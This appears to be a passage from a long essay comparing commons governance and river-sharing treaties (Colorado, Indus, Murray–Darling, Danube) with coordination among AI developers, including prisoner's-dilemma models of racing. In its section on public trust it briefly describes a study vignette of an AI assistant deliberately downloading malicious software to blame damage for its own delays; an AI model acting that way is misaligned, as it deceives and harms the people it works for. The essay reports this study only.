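After each discussion, players returned to their terminals, decided in private, and learned only the group's total. They broke their promises just 13 per cent of the time, and only 5 per cent when each had ten tokens, although theory predicted that talking would change nothing because nobody could enforce a promise. When the total was too high, players scolded the unknown culprit. One complained that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", and such remarks alone often got the culprit to comply again.

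Fines alone worked less well. A player paid a fee of between 5 and 20 cents to take between 10 and 80 cents from another player, and the group lost both sums. Groups that could fine but not talk gained nothing from punishing once those losses were subtracted. Some players who had been fined took revenge on the more restrained players, whom they suspected of fining them. Groups that talked once and then used fines had a result of 85 per cent before subtracting the losses and 69 per cent after, which was only a little better than the result for groups that talked before every round.

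The groups with the best results had written their own rules. Six groups of experienced players had the chance to agree on a limit and a scale of fines. Four did, and then broke their agreements 4 per cent of the time. The other two reached 56 per cent of the maximum, with a breach rate of 42 per cent. This fits the principle that users should help to make the rules, but the groups chose whether to agree, and those that found agreement easy might have done well anyway.

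Later experiments confirm the value of talking but give mixed results on fines. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports that communication was more effective than penalties in a more realistic game, run by a team that included Ostrom, in which players moved around a screen collecting tokens. A 2016 experiment, *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found that fines did not increase cooperation whether or not players could talk. But *Covenants before the swords* (Koch, Nikiforakis and Noussair, 2021) found that talking and fining together worked better than either alone in groups whose members stood to gain unequal amounts. Even then, earnings stayed well below the maximum, because players compromised between the most profitable plan and the most equal one.

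These experiments are good evidence that people can keep agreements without an outside enforcer, but weaker evidence about monitoring, which was the strongest result from the field studies. In the games with fines, the computer showed everyone what each player had done, accurately and free of charge. On a canal, somebody has to go and look, and that person might take a bribe. The basic game also put all eight players in the same position, with nobody upstream.

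### Communities that do not fit the list

Some institutions work without one or more of the principles. Herding groups in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, often have overlapping pastures and negotiate access as the need arises. Critics cite such cases to argue that Ostrom's first principle, which calls for clear boundaries, is too rigid, though several of these critics want flexible boundaries rather than none. Boundaries are also easier to define for canals than for pasture, because water goes only where the channel takes it.

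Cleaver found that people in villages in western Zimbabwe preferred spending time reaching agreement to setting up penalties. The village that managed its water best also had the liveliest social life. This suggests that close ties can partly replace fines, which is less encouraging for groups without such ties.

A community can also adopt a principle without applying it. Of three Indian communities with graduated penalties for forest offences, only the one that strictly applied them managed its forest well. Cleaver and others warn that powerful local people can take over an assembly meant to represent everyone. Even Valencia's canals lasted through periods when most irrigators had no vote, so a system's survival is weak evidence that it gave most users a say or treated them fairly. Cox and colleagues respond to such exceptions by treating the principles as features that make success more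 likely but are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

Outside markets can also weaken local rules. Bardhan found less cooperation on Indian canals with close links to towns and markets. Farmers with other ways to earn a living lose less if the canal fails. In Ostrom's long-lasting cases, by contrast, the same families farmed the same plots year after year, expected their grandchildren to do so, and did not differ greatly in wealth or skills.

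The hardest objection to answer is several researchers' doubt that principles drawn from villages apply to much larger systems. Cox and colleagues did not test the principles on such systems. They think some would plausibly still apply, including fair sharing of costs, ways to settle disputes, and a say for those affected, but they also expect different problems to need different institutions. Tradable permits, for example, reduced sulphur dioxide pollution from American power stations but might work less well for carbon dioxide. Cox and colleagues likewise distinguish common-pool resources from public goods, and their 77 cases concern only common-pool resources.

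## Why do some river agreements hold while others break?

A farmer in Valencia can watch the gate upstream, but a government usually has to rely on gauges and reports to learn how much water its neighbour takes, and the neighbour may control both. When an agreement breaks down, states within a federation can go to court, though a case may take many years. Sovereign countries often don't have that option.

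The Colorado River crosses both state and national borders, running 1,400 miles from the Rocky Mountains through the south-western United States and into Mexico. About 40 million people, 30 Native American tribes and 5.5 million acres of farmland depend on it. Its users have good flow records, a century of law and a federal government that owns the main dams. Even so, in 2026 the seven American states that share the river failed to agree on how to handle a shortage, while the United States and Mexico succeeded.

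### More promises than water

In 1922, negotiators for the seven Colorado River states signed a compact that split the river at Lee Ferry, in northern Arizona. Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming, which lie mostly upstream of that point, form the Upper Basin. Arizona, California and Nevada form the Lower Basin. Each basin could use 7.5 million acre-feet a year. An acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres, which the science magazine Eos equates to a year's supply for two to four houses.

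The compact also let the Lower Basin increase its use by a further million acre-feet, and in 1944 the United States promised Mexico 1.5 million by treaty. In millions of acre-feet a year, the promises come to

7.5 + 7.5 + 1 + 1.5 = 17.5.

The Colorado River's natural flow, meaning the flow before anyone takes water out, has averaged only about 14.7 million acre-feet a year, according to Inside Climate News' *Fearing ‘Catastrophic Impacts’ From Water Cuts, Nevada Sues Feds Over Colorado River*. The negotiators had relied on measurements from a short period that turned out to be unusually wet. Between 2020 and 2024, after two decades of drought that climate change has made worse, the average was 11.2 million acre-feet.

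The compact does not say plainly who bears such a loss. The Upper Basin states undertook not to cause the flow at Lee Ferry to fall below 75 million acre-feet over any ten years, an average of 7.5 million a year. If they had to let that much pass whatever the weather, the recent flow would leave them

11.2 − 7.5 = 3.7 million acre-feet a year,

before anyone set water aside for Mexico. The Upper Basin used an average of 3.8 million in those years, according to the Department of the Interior's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations* (2026). So the four states would have been slightly over their limit while using about half of what the compact had promised them.

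Lower Basin officials read the clause as a guarantee and add half of Mexico's water, bringing the ten-year total to 82.5 million acre-feet. Upper Basin officials stress the word "cause" and argue that they have broken no promise if drought, rather than their own use, has reduced the flow. No court has settled the dispute, and for most of the century none needed to, because plenty of water flowed downstream anyway.

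Percentage shares would have spread the loss automatically, as the fixed weirs on the Turia do. The Upper Basin states used percentages when they divided their own half of the river in 1948, because they could not be sure how much water would be left for them. Colorado got 51.75 percent, Utah 23 percent, Wyoming 14 percent and New Mexico 11.25 percent.

Large reservoirs hid the problem. Lake Powell, just above Lee Ferry, and Lake Mead, further down, can together hold several years of the river's flow. Total use between 2020 and 2024, including evaporation, averaged 13.1 million acre-feet a year. This was 1.9 million more than the river supplied, and most of the difference came from storage. Farmers at the end of a canal without a reservoir would have noticed such a deficit within days. The Colorado's reservoirs let the states put off the argument for years, which left them less water to bargain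 with when it came. By August 2026 the two lakes together held less water than at any time since Lake Powell began to fill in 1963.

### Seven states and no deal

The states had agreed on smaller things. Guidelines adopted in 2007 cut deliveries to parts of the Lower Basin in steps as Lake Mead fell, and drought plans in 2019 added further cuts. Both expire at the end of 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation, the part of the Interior Department that runs the federal dams, began work on replacements in June 2023. The states missed a federal deadline in November 2025, as Axios' *Arizona seeks federal action on Colorado River* (2025) reported, and Arizona's leaders asked the department to step in. The bureau then evaluated six plans. Its page on *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations* records that the states never reached consensus on a long-term arrangement.

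The Lower Basin states agreed among themselves and offered to give up 1.25 million acre-feet a year. On 1 May 2026 they offered at least 700,000 acre-feet of additional savings by the end of 2028, according to the Colorado River Board of California's *Lower Basin States Advance Plan to Deliver More Than 3.2 Million Acre-Feet* (2026). They also wanted the Upper Basin to accept enforceable cuts.

The Upper Basin replied that it already takes cuts. Most of its farmers depend on each year's melting snow and have no reservoir like Lake Mead upstream, so many get less water in a dry year. "We take involuntary, hydrology-driven cuts every single time there is a drought", Wyoming's chief negotiator, Brandon Gebhart, told Inside Climate News. This is a fair description of the physical difference between the basins, but it doesn't settle who should refill the reservoirs, because those cuts don't send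 any extra water to Lake Powell.

The states' different prospects without a deal help to explain the deadlock. In the Lower Basin, the interior secretary can reduce deliveries from Lake Mead. In the Upper Basin, state officials decide which farmers may open their headgates, and the secretary controls only the federal reservoirs. An Upper Basin governor who rejected a deal with compulsory cuts would therefore face a federal plan that probably did not include them. The Supreme Court might one day enforce the ten-year total at Lee Ferry, but that risk was years away and uncertain, while compulsory cuts would anger farmers at once.

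Each state in effect held a veto, and a veto is most useful to whoever minds failure least. Tribes, which had no seat at the 1922 talks, have met the same difficulty. *Native American tribes came together to secure their rights to Colorado River* (Hager and Olalde, 2026) reports that four states were stalling a settlement that tribes had negotiated to resolve the largest outstanding claim to the river.

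Arizona refused to ratify the Colorado River Compact because it feared that California would take too much of the Lower Basin's share. In 1928 Congress bypassed Arizona's veto by letting the compact take effect with only six states, on condition that California accepted a limit on its water use. Arizona did not ratify the compact until 1944.

### The Interior Department decides

On 21 August 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed a framework for 2027 to 2036, which sets the range within which future rules must fall, and the first operating rules, which apply only to 2027 and 2028. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) lists the cuts each state will take if the Lower Basin states carry out their own plan for sharing them. The percentages below are each state's cut as a share of its legal entitlement.

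| State or basin | Entitlement, acre-feet a year | Cut in each of 2027 and 2028 | Share of entitlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2,800,000 | 760,000 | 27% |
| California | 4,400,000 | 440,000 | 10% |
| Nevada | 300,000 | 50,000 | 17% |
| Lower Basin | 7,500,000 | 1,250,000 | 17% |
| Upper Basin | 7,500,000 | None required | 0% |

Arizona's cut in Colorado River water is 48 per cent larger than its previous one, according to ABC15's *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%* (2026). It falls mainly on the Central Arizona Project, a canal that carries river water to Phoenix and Tucson. Arizona needed California's votes in Congress to get the canal built, so in 1968, when shortages seemed remote, it agreed that California would get its water first in a shortage.

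The cuts are smaller than they look, because the department subtracts them from entitlements that the states were not fully using. After the cut, the Lower Basin is allowed to take 6.25 million acre-feet a year, and if it makes the promised savings it will take about 5.9 million. That would be around 0.6 million less than its average use of 6.5 million between 2020 and 2024, when the yearly deficit was 1.9 million. David Feldman, a water policy scholar at the University of California, Irvine, told Inside Climate News that stabilising the supply would require annual cuts of at least 3 million and probably 4 million.

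Later rules could be much harsher. The framework allows Lower Basin cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet a year, according to Holland & Hart's *Interior Releases Colorado River ROD and Inaugural Guidelines* (2026). Nevada calculates that its supply could drop from 300,000 acre-feet to 86,500. If forecasts show Lake Mead falling below 1,010 feet above sea level, a level critical for generating electricity, the Interior Department must hold emergency talks with the states. It must start work on the next set of rules by 1 October 2027, and the current rules set no precedent.

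Two-year rules are attractive because nobody can predict the river's flow. But they prevent cities and farmers from planning far ahead, and the states will be negotiating almost continuously. The department has allowed the states to replace its terms with their own if they reach an agreement.

Much of what the department imposed for the first two years was the Lower Basin's own proposal. Ted Cooke, a former general manager of the Central Arizona Project, told Axios for *Feds announce Colorado River cuts for Arizona* (2026) that this was "as good as it gets" under the plan the department had published in July. The backstop authority could therefore adopt a way of dividing the shortage that Arizona, California and Nevada had worked out, instead of devising its own. It left the dispute between the two basins unresolved.

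### The dispute moves to court

Nevada sued three days later. It has the smallest share of the seven states, but about three-quarters of its people get 90 per cent of their water from the river. Nevada's lawyers argue that the ten-year plan breaks the compact and other river law, and unfairly spares the Upper Basin. They asked the federal district court in Nevada to order the bureau to withdraw the plan.

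*Arizona Joins Nevada's Lawsuit Challenging Federal Colorado River Plan* (Casanova, 2026) reports that Arizona asked to join the case on 16 October. The Central Arizona Project followed later that month, alleging that someone is already breaching the compact and that the federal plan lets the breach continue (Edwards, 2026, *Colorado River water fight escalates as Arizona heavyweight to join Trump lawsuit*). At the same time, the project's managers were trying to finish an agreement with California and Nevada to cover the years to 2028. By 6 November the federal government was asking for more time to respond to the suit (Klepp, 2026, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*).

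The allegation of a breach depends on how much water passes Lee Ferry. According to minutes from the Colorado River Board of California (2026), before the drought worsened the bureau had planned to release 7.48 million acre-feet from Lake Powell in the 2026 water year. It would have been the fourth year in five at or below that level. For the 2027 water year, the bureau expects to release between 6 and 7 million acre-feet, to keep the lake high enough for the dam to work safely. Each year of low releases lowers the ten-year total, so the disagreement over the word "cause" is becoming harder to avoid.

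Few people involved in the Colorado River dispute want a judge to settle it. In KUER's *‘Everybody loses’ if Colordao River compact heads to Supreme Court, experts say* (2026), Anne Castle, a former senior Interior Department official, called it "very risky business" to let nine Supreme Court justices decide how the river works. She also told Inside Climate News that a court was unlikely to take over operations, so the department would keep running the dams during the case. Nevada's lead negotiator, John Entsminger, said he hoped the suit would push the states back towards a settlement.

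The federal government thus prevented a gap in the rules, which is a real service when 40 million people need water in January. It did much less to bring the two sides together, because its powers were strong over one of them and weak over the other. (A government that could bind American AI developers but not Chinese ones would be in a similar position.)

### An agreement with Mexico in the same drought

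On 2 September 2026, twelve days after Burgum's decision, American and Mexican officials signed an agreement in El Paso to share Colorado River shortages (Wallace, 2026, *US, Mexico agree to share CO River shortages*). Mexico will take 250,000 acre-feet less in each of 2027 and 2028, which is a sixth of its allotment of 1.5 million. The Lower Basin is also losing a sixth, or 1.25 million of its 7.5 million acre-feet.

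The 1944 treaty entitles Mexico to a fixed volume of water, but in an extraordinary drought that volume can be reduced in the same proportion as American use. The International Boundary and Water Commission, a standing body with members from both countries, can also add detailed decisions, called minutes, once both governments approve them. This lets negotiators adapt the treaty without reopening it. The September agreement, Minute 334, was made this way and replaces measures from two earlier minutes. In one of those, signed in 2024, Mexico had agreed to save at least 400,000 acre-feet.

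Minute 334 also gives Mexico some protection and benefits. If Lake Mead is likely to recover to 1,125 feet, the two governments will discuss sending Mexico a proportional share of any extra water. If conditions get worse, they will discuss further cuts for 2028. Mexico can keep storing part of its allocation. Both countries will measure the salt in water crossing the border and share the data, because salt becomes more concentrated as the flow drops. The two governments and a group of charities will each pay a third of about $5.6 million to maintain and monitor restored habitat.

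The comparison with the seven states makes the treaty look a little better than it is. Only two governments had to agree, the cut was modest, and Mexico had poor alternatives because it is downstream of every American dam on the river. American officials also could not work out Mexico's proportion until they had settled the Lower Basin's. But the two governments did not have to debate from scratch who should bear a shortage, which the states had spent three years debating.

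The same treaty obliges Mexico to deliver 1.75 million acre-feet from the Rio Grande every five years, and Mexico had fallen behind. In March 2025 the United States refused a request to send a small amount of Colorado River water to Tijuana, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In December, days after President Trump threatened new tariffs, Mexico agreed to send an extra 202,000 acre-feet from the Rio Grande, Fortune (2025) reported. Each country is upstream of the other somewhere, so both have a reason to keep the treaty. Trump had tied the threat to the overdue water, but tariffs also hurt industries unconnected to the river, and such pressure can secure a delivery but wreck a later negotiation.

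### The Indus: a treaty that outlasted wars

India and Pakistan signed the Indus Waters Treaty in 1960, after years of mediation by the World Bank. They divided six rivers between them instead of sharing the flow of each. India got the use of the three eastern rivers, and Pakistan got most of the use of the three western ones, which carry about four-fifths of the water. India may build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers, but the treaty limits how much water the plants can hold back. Each country appoints a commissioner, and the two exchange data and inspect works on the rivers. Disputes they cannot resolve go to a neutral expert or a court of arbitration.

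The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 gave India most of the use of three eastern rivers and Pakistan most of the use of three western ones. This left little to argue about in a dry year, because neither side had to calculate the other's share of a shrinking river. The treaty survived wars in 1965 and 1971 and fighting in Kashmir in 1999.

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day India announced that it was holding the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan stopped supporting cross-border terrorism. The treaty has no clause that allows one party to suspend it. In June, a court of arbitration with a pending case under the treaty held that India's announcement did not end the court's authority over that case. India rejected the ruling.

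India was already unhappy with the treaty before the attack. In January 2023 it formally asked to change the treaty, complaining of how Pakistan had handled a dispute over two hydroelectric projects. It asked again in August 2024, citing population growth and its need for clean energy. The attack was therefore not the only cause, but it gave India a reason to act that no water commissioner could have removed.

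India also lost little by leaving, because Pakistan's farms depend on the western rivers and India needs nothing comparable from Pakistan. In the short run, India's shortage of large reservoirs on those rivers protected Pakistan, since India could not stop the high summer flows without them. India had built few, partly because the treaty forbade them. It could still withhold data and alter the timing of smaller flows, and over many years it could build more dams. When floods threatened in August 2025, India warned Pakistan, but through its diplomats instead of the treaty's commissioners.

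Other governments have stepped back from river basin organizations without a war or an attack. Egypt froze its participation in the Nile Basin Initiative in 2010 after upstream countries signed a framework agreement it opposed. Kyrgyzstan froze its participation in the International Fund for Saving the Aral Sea in 2016, complaining that the fund ignored its interests.

### The Murray–Darling: a limit without enough meters

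Australia's Murray–Darling basin covers parts of four states and all of the capital territory. Unlike many basins, by 2017 it had a legal limit on total water use, water rights that farmers could trade, and a federal authority to oversee the basin's management plan. The federal government had also spent billions of dollars buying water rights from farmers so that more water would stay in the rivers.

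In July 2017 the television programme *Four Corners* reported that some large cotton growers on the Barwon–Darling, in northern New South Wales, were taking water they had no right to, and that some meters did not work or showed signs of tampering. The state government asked Ken Matthews, a former head of the National Water Commission, to investigate. He found the state's enforcement ineffectual. Investigators had too few staff, and serious cases had gone undecided for long periods.

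A limit on total use is hard to enforce when much of the use is unmeasured. In Mula, a flooded field showed who had stolen water. On the Barwon–Darling, by contrast, farms can be many miles apart, and a neighbour who hears a pump at night cannot easily tell whether its owner is allowed to run it. Honest farmers downstream saw the river drop but did not know how much of the fall was due to drought. Farmers in that position limit their own use on the promise that others will do the same, and they have no way to check whether that promise is being kept.

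The scandal led to stronger institutions. New South Wales set up an independent regulator in 2018, which uses satellite images as well as inspectors and takes offenders to court. A federal Inspector-General of Water Compliance followed in 2021. The state also required tamper-evident meters, starting with the largest pumps, although many smaller users missed the deadlines. Both the regulator and the meters depended on a government that could compel irrigators to accept them. A commission of sovereign countries might have found the same problem but been unable to fix it.

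### The Danube: when most members gain

The Danube and its tributaries drain more countries than any other river system. Fourteen of them and the European Union belong to the International Commission for the Protection of the Danube River, which works under a convention signed in 1994. The commission deals mainly with pollution, which makes its task easier than dividing scarce water.

If Arizona gets another acre-foot of water from the Colorado, someone else on the river goes without. Clean water is closer to a public good, in that one country can gain without another losing. When Vienna treats its sewage, people in Vienna, Bratislava and Budapest all have cleaner water. Upstream countries can still be tempted to leave the cost to others, since part of the benefit goes to their neighbours downstream.

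The commission's members also share useful information that takes little effort to provide. They test the water by common methods at stations along the river and run a warning system for accidents. In January 2000 a dam at a gold-processing plant in Baia Mare, Romania, burst and released water containing cyanide. The cyanide killed fish in the Tisza in Hungary and flowed into the Danube. Warnings let towns downstream close their water intakes before it arrived.

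It is harder to say how much cleaner the commission has made the river. Nutrient pollution fell sharply in the 1990s, but a large part of the fall came from the collapse of fertiliser use and heavy industry in the former communist countries. European Union law, which binds nine of the fourteen countries, has since required sewage treatment, and the union has helped to pay for it. Progress has been slower outside the union. Belgrade, with well over a million people, was still discharging untreated sewage in the 2020s. Shared benefits made it easier for the countries to agree, but much of the clean-up that followed depended on money and enforceable law.

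### What comparisons of many treaties show

Researchers have compared large numbers of shared rivers because a single river can show how an agreement works or fails but is a poor guide to how often. *International waters* (Wolf, Yoffe and Giordano, 2003) covers 1,831 dealings between countries over water from 1948 to 1999, ranging from friendly statements to military action. About two-thirds were cooperative. Only 37 involved violence, and 30 of those were between Israel and its neighbours. A dry climate did not by itself predict conflict. The risk was greater where something changed quickly, such as when a dam was built or a country became independent, and no institution could handle the change.

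Later studies looked at what treaties contain. Tir and Stinnett (2012), in *Weathering climate change*, counted four features: joint monitoring, a way to resolve disputes, enforcement provisions, and a body to which the parties delegate some authority. Pairs of countries ran a higher risk of militarised conflict as water became scarcer, but treaties with more of these features reduced that risk.

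In *Climate change, conflict, and cooperation*, Dinar, Katz and colleagues (2015) compared pairs of countries between 1948 and 2001 and found more cooperation under treaties whose water-sharing rules were both specific and flexible. A rule that gives each country a percentage of the measured flow meets both conditions, because it defines each share exactly and the amount changes with the river. A fixed volume is specific but does not adjust to the flow, while a promise of "equitable use" can adapt but leaves each country's share undefined. The 1944 treaty gives Mexico a fixed volume but cuts it proportionally in drought, so it is closer to the successful type than the 1922 compact is.

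These results fit the cases, but countries on good terms probably find it easier to write detailed treaties and would cooperate more even without them. The researchers adjust statistically for other differences between countries, such as wealth and political system, but they cannot assign treaties at random. The outcomes they measure also differ from what an irrigator would call success, because two countries can avoid fighting while the river between them dries up.

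### Causes of failure

Fixed shares of a changing quantity are the weakness in these agreements best supported by evidence, because both the Colorado's history and the comparison of treaties point to it. Switching to percentages is simple on paper but difficult to do late, since anyone who already holds a generous fixed share will lose by it. The Upper Basin states chose percentages in 1948, before they had much water to lose.

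Requiring unanimity did harm on the Colorado because some states expected to do tolerably well without a deal. The three Lower Basin states partly got around the requirement by agreeing among themselves, but they could not close a gap that all seven states had helped create. Unanimity matters less where everyone wants roughly the same thing, as on much of the Danube.

How easily a country can leave a river agreement depends mainly on geography. India is upstream of Pakistan, so it could set a treaty aside with little immediate harm to itself. But Egypt, at the bottom of the Nile, stepped back too, which suggests that a country will leave even from a weak position if staying would mean endorsing terms it fears. The United States and Mexico have more to lose by leaving their treaty because it covers two rivers, and each country needs the other to honour it on a different one.

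The Murray–Darling is only one case of unmeasured use, but it is consistent with the village studies, in which having monitors who answer to users was among the best predictors of success. It also shows that a wealthy country with good laws can neglect measurement for years.

Designers of water institutions can do least about breakdowns caused by politics outside the river. They can give each side more to lose, as the link between the Colorado and the Rio Grande does, and they can keep engineers talking when ministers are not. The Indus commissioners kept talking through three rounds of fighting, but better gauges on the western rivers would not have protected the treaty from the political fallout of the attack at Pahalgam.

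## Is the danger from AI enough like a shared river?

AI developers may be more like the states dividing the Colorado or the countries cleaning up the Danube, depending on what they share. They could plausibly share the total risk that society is willing to bear, trust in the industry, or knowledge of how to make AI safe. Trust is the most like canal water. Protection from catastrophe and published safety knowledge are public goods, so getting anyone to pay for them is a bigger problem than dividing them fairly.

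### The total risk society will bear

Suppose the public would tolerate a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe each year before forcing the government to shut the industry down. A company whose models carried a risk of 0.6 per cent would leave only 0.4 per cent for its rivals. The tolerated risk would then be a common-pool resource that developers would need to share.

A sensible risk budget would probably be small. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from the value American policymakers put on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual GDP per head.

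But nobody has set such a budget. A canal runs dry when farmers take too much, but no physical limit stops a sixth company from adding to a danger that five others have already made intolerable. A government could create scarcity by setting a limit and issuing permits, as the United States did for sulphur dioxide from power stations. However, regulators can measure sulphur dioxide by the tonne, while nobody can yet measure a model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe to within a tenth of a per cent.

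Risk also adds up differently from water. Suppose five companies each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9 per cent,

which is close to the sum of the five. If one company is careless and its own chance is 10 per cent, the total rises to 13.5 per cent. The four careful companies could then eliminate their own risk entirely and the total would fall only to 10 per cent. On a canal, 100 units saved are worth the same to the farmers below, whichever farmer above them does the saving. With AI, it matters much more who shows restraint.

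*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead assumes that the danger depends only on the most advanced developer. A rival just behind the leader then adds no danger, so a pause by that rival would not reduce it. Both assumptions are simplifications, but developers cannot divide risk into shares under either one.

Protection from catastrophe is therefore better described as a public good. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, compare AI safety to other public goods such as a stable climate and the eradication of disease. They expect free-riding to leave the world with too little safety. They also warn that if the label makes safety everyone's responsibility, the few companies and governments that create most of the risk may find it easier to avoid blame.

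### Public and political trust

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and share prices fell at electricity companies that had nothing to do with it. The American nuclear industry then set up a safety institute, whose founding chairman said that each operator was "a hostage of each other licensee". In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) extend Ostrom's theory to cases like this. They argue that companies share a reputation when outsiders cannot easily tell them apart, so one company's mistake damages something they all use.

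They cite earlier research showing how far the harm can spread. When one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by an average of 1 per cent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that had made the mistake. Governments also sometimes treat an industry as a single offender. The US federal government could not establish which companies had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee for the clean-up.

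Barnett and King then tested the idea on the American chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. After the leak, an accident at one American chemical company harmed the others more than earlier accidents had. This harm decreased after the industry adopted a common safety programme, Responsible Care.

There is some evidence that people also lump AI systems together. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), about 1,400 people took part in two experiments. Some read about an assistant that deliberately downloaded malicious software at work so it could blame the damage for its own delays. Others read about one that followed normal procedure. In the second experiment, the assistant had a name and was either an AI or a human. People who read about the misbehaving AI thought worse of AIs in general, but reading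 about the misbehaving human did not lower people's opinion of humans in general. These reactions to a short story don't show whether customers would stop using a rival company's product.

Public trust in AI developers fits the definition of a common-pool resource fairly well. A new developer benefits from the public's goodwill whether or not it helped to earn it, and a scandal leaves less goodwill for everyone. A company that releases a risky model early keeps the revenue, while its competitors share the backlash. But trust can grow back, and it is shared only while outsiders cannot tell which developers are careful. If customers could tell, a safer company might gain from a rival's scandal.

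Protecting trust is also a different aim from preventing harm. Barnett and King note that researchers have found no evidence that several important self-regulation schemes reduced their members' harmful practices, although the schemes benefited the industries that ran them. A shared reputation may give AI companies a reason to form an association, but it could reassure the public without making any model safer.

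### Safety knowledge

If one company discovers a reliable way to tell when a model is lying, any number of others can use the method without using it up. But the company can keep it secret, at least for a while. Safety knowledge is therefore a public good only after somebody publishes it. If a few companies share it only among themselves, it is what economists call a club good, like an academic journal that only subscribers can read.

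Producing safety knowledge uses scarce resources, including researchers' time, money and compute. Some safety work also makes models more capable, which gives companies and governments a reason to withhold it. Blomquist and colleagues count shutdown mechanisms and incident response plans among the easier things to share. Better methods for understanding a model's internal workings are harder to share, because they might also help a competitor build a stronger model. Companies might also do less safety research if everyone expected them to give the results away.

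One part of safety knowledge, the standard test questions developers use to compare models, does become less useful with use. If the questions end up in the data used to train new models, good scores no longer mean much. Garrido-Merchán gives this as a reason to treat knowledge as a commons, since copying a test takes no effort but someone has to do the work of keeping it useful. He makes the most developed case for governing AI resources in Ostrom's way, and it suits shared tests well. However, the five resources he classifies do not include the risk of catastrophe.

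Knowledge differs from risk because one good discovery can help everyone, while one careless company can undo the work of four careful ones. Developers could usefully share test methods without agreeing on anything else, but this would not stop any of them from racing.

### Farmers and developers compared

The kind of good matters less if the people sharing it can bargain. The table compares the long-lasting irrigation communities Ostrom studied with today's frontier developers.

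| | Lasting irrigation communities | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parties | Dozens to thousands of farmers | A handful of companies, mainly in two countries |
| How visible use is | Neighbours can see an open gate or a flooded field | Outsiders can see a released model, but not a training run or a model in internal use |
| How fast conditions change | River flow varies, but crops and canals change slowly | New models replace the leading ones within months |
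| Whether damage can be undone | Usually, by the next harvest or after repairs | Trust may recover, but a large enough catastrophe would be permanent |
| How long parties expect to deal with each other | For generations, on the same plots | Unknown, and some expect the race to be over within years |
| What the winner gains | A better harvest this year | Possibly a lasting lead over everyone else |

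The number of parties is the only factor that clearly makes agreement easier for the developers. Nobody knows how large the winner's prize would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between countries to build AI far more capable than people, and lets the winner's advantage vary from nothing to everything. The assumed size of the prize affects whether the parties expect to meet again, and a simple game shows why that matters.

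### A contest that may end

Suppose two developers face a prisoner's dilemma in which each chooses between restraint and racing in every round. If both show restraint, each earns 3 points. If both race, each earns 1. If only one races, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. In a single round, a developer earns more by racing whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both show restraint than if both race.

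When the game repeats, a developer can promise to show restraint until the other races, and to race for ever afterwards. Whether this promise works depends on how much the players care about later rounds. Let the discount factor, d, be what a point in the next round is worth today. Lasting restraint is then worth

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3 / (1 − d).

A developer that cheats now gets 5 points once and 1 point in every later round, which is worth

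5 + d / (1 − d).

Restraint pays at least as well if

d ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

The top of the fraction is what a cheat gains today, and the bottom is how much worse mutual racing is than cheating alone.

Now suppose that both players use a discount factor of 0.9, and that each round also has a 10 per cent chance of ending the contest, with no later payoffs for either. A point in the next round is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 today instead of 0.9, because the next round may never happen.

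| Chance that a round ends the contest | Effective discount factor | Value of restraint | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 30.0 | 14.0 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 15.8 | 9.3 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

Restraint holds at a 10 per cent chance and fails at 50 per cent, with the tipping point at about 44 per cent. The players are equally patient in every row, but the threat that others will race later does little to deter them when there may be no future.

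Farmers' competition for water has no such end. A farmer who steals water this August cannot also take next August's water, and will still need the neighbours' help to clear the canal in spring. When a farmer dies or sells up, whoever takes over the field inherits the same place on the canal. A drought can ruin a year's crop, but the farmers still have reasons to cooperate the next year.

### When restraint removes the danger

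In the simple game, the chance of ending is the same whether or not the players race. But if the ending is a catastrophe, racing should make it more likely. Suppose, then, that the contest never ends while both developers show restraint, but has a 50 per cent chance of ending after any round in which either one races. Restraint is now worth 30 points and cheating still only 5.8. A 50 per cent chance of ending destroyed the agreement in the simple game, but here it sustains the agreement because the developers face that risk only if one of them races.

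Fudenberg and Koh analyse this possibility in a fuller model. Two companies each choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading company is level with or behind safety research. If it gets ahead, a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits may happen at any time, at a constant rate *λ* in the simplest version. Each company's profit grows at a rate *α* with its own progress and shrinks at a rate *β* with its rival's.

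If both companies race instead of keeping level with safety research, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). When the danger *λ* is smaller than this, the companies cannot sustain restraint, because each does better by racing. When *λ* is larger than (1 − *g*)*α*, a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does, so permanent racing by both is no longer stable. Between these two values, both outcomes are stable, and each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

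Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, which puts the two boundaries at 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries and so favours restraint. An institution could do the most good in the middle range, since it might persuade each company that the other will hold back.

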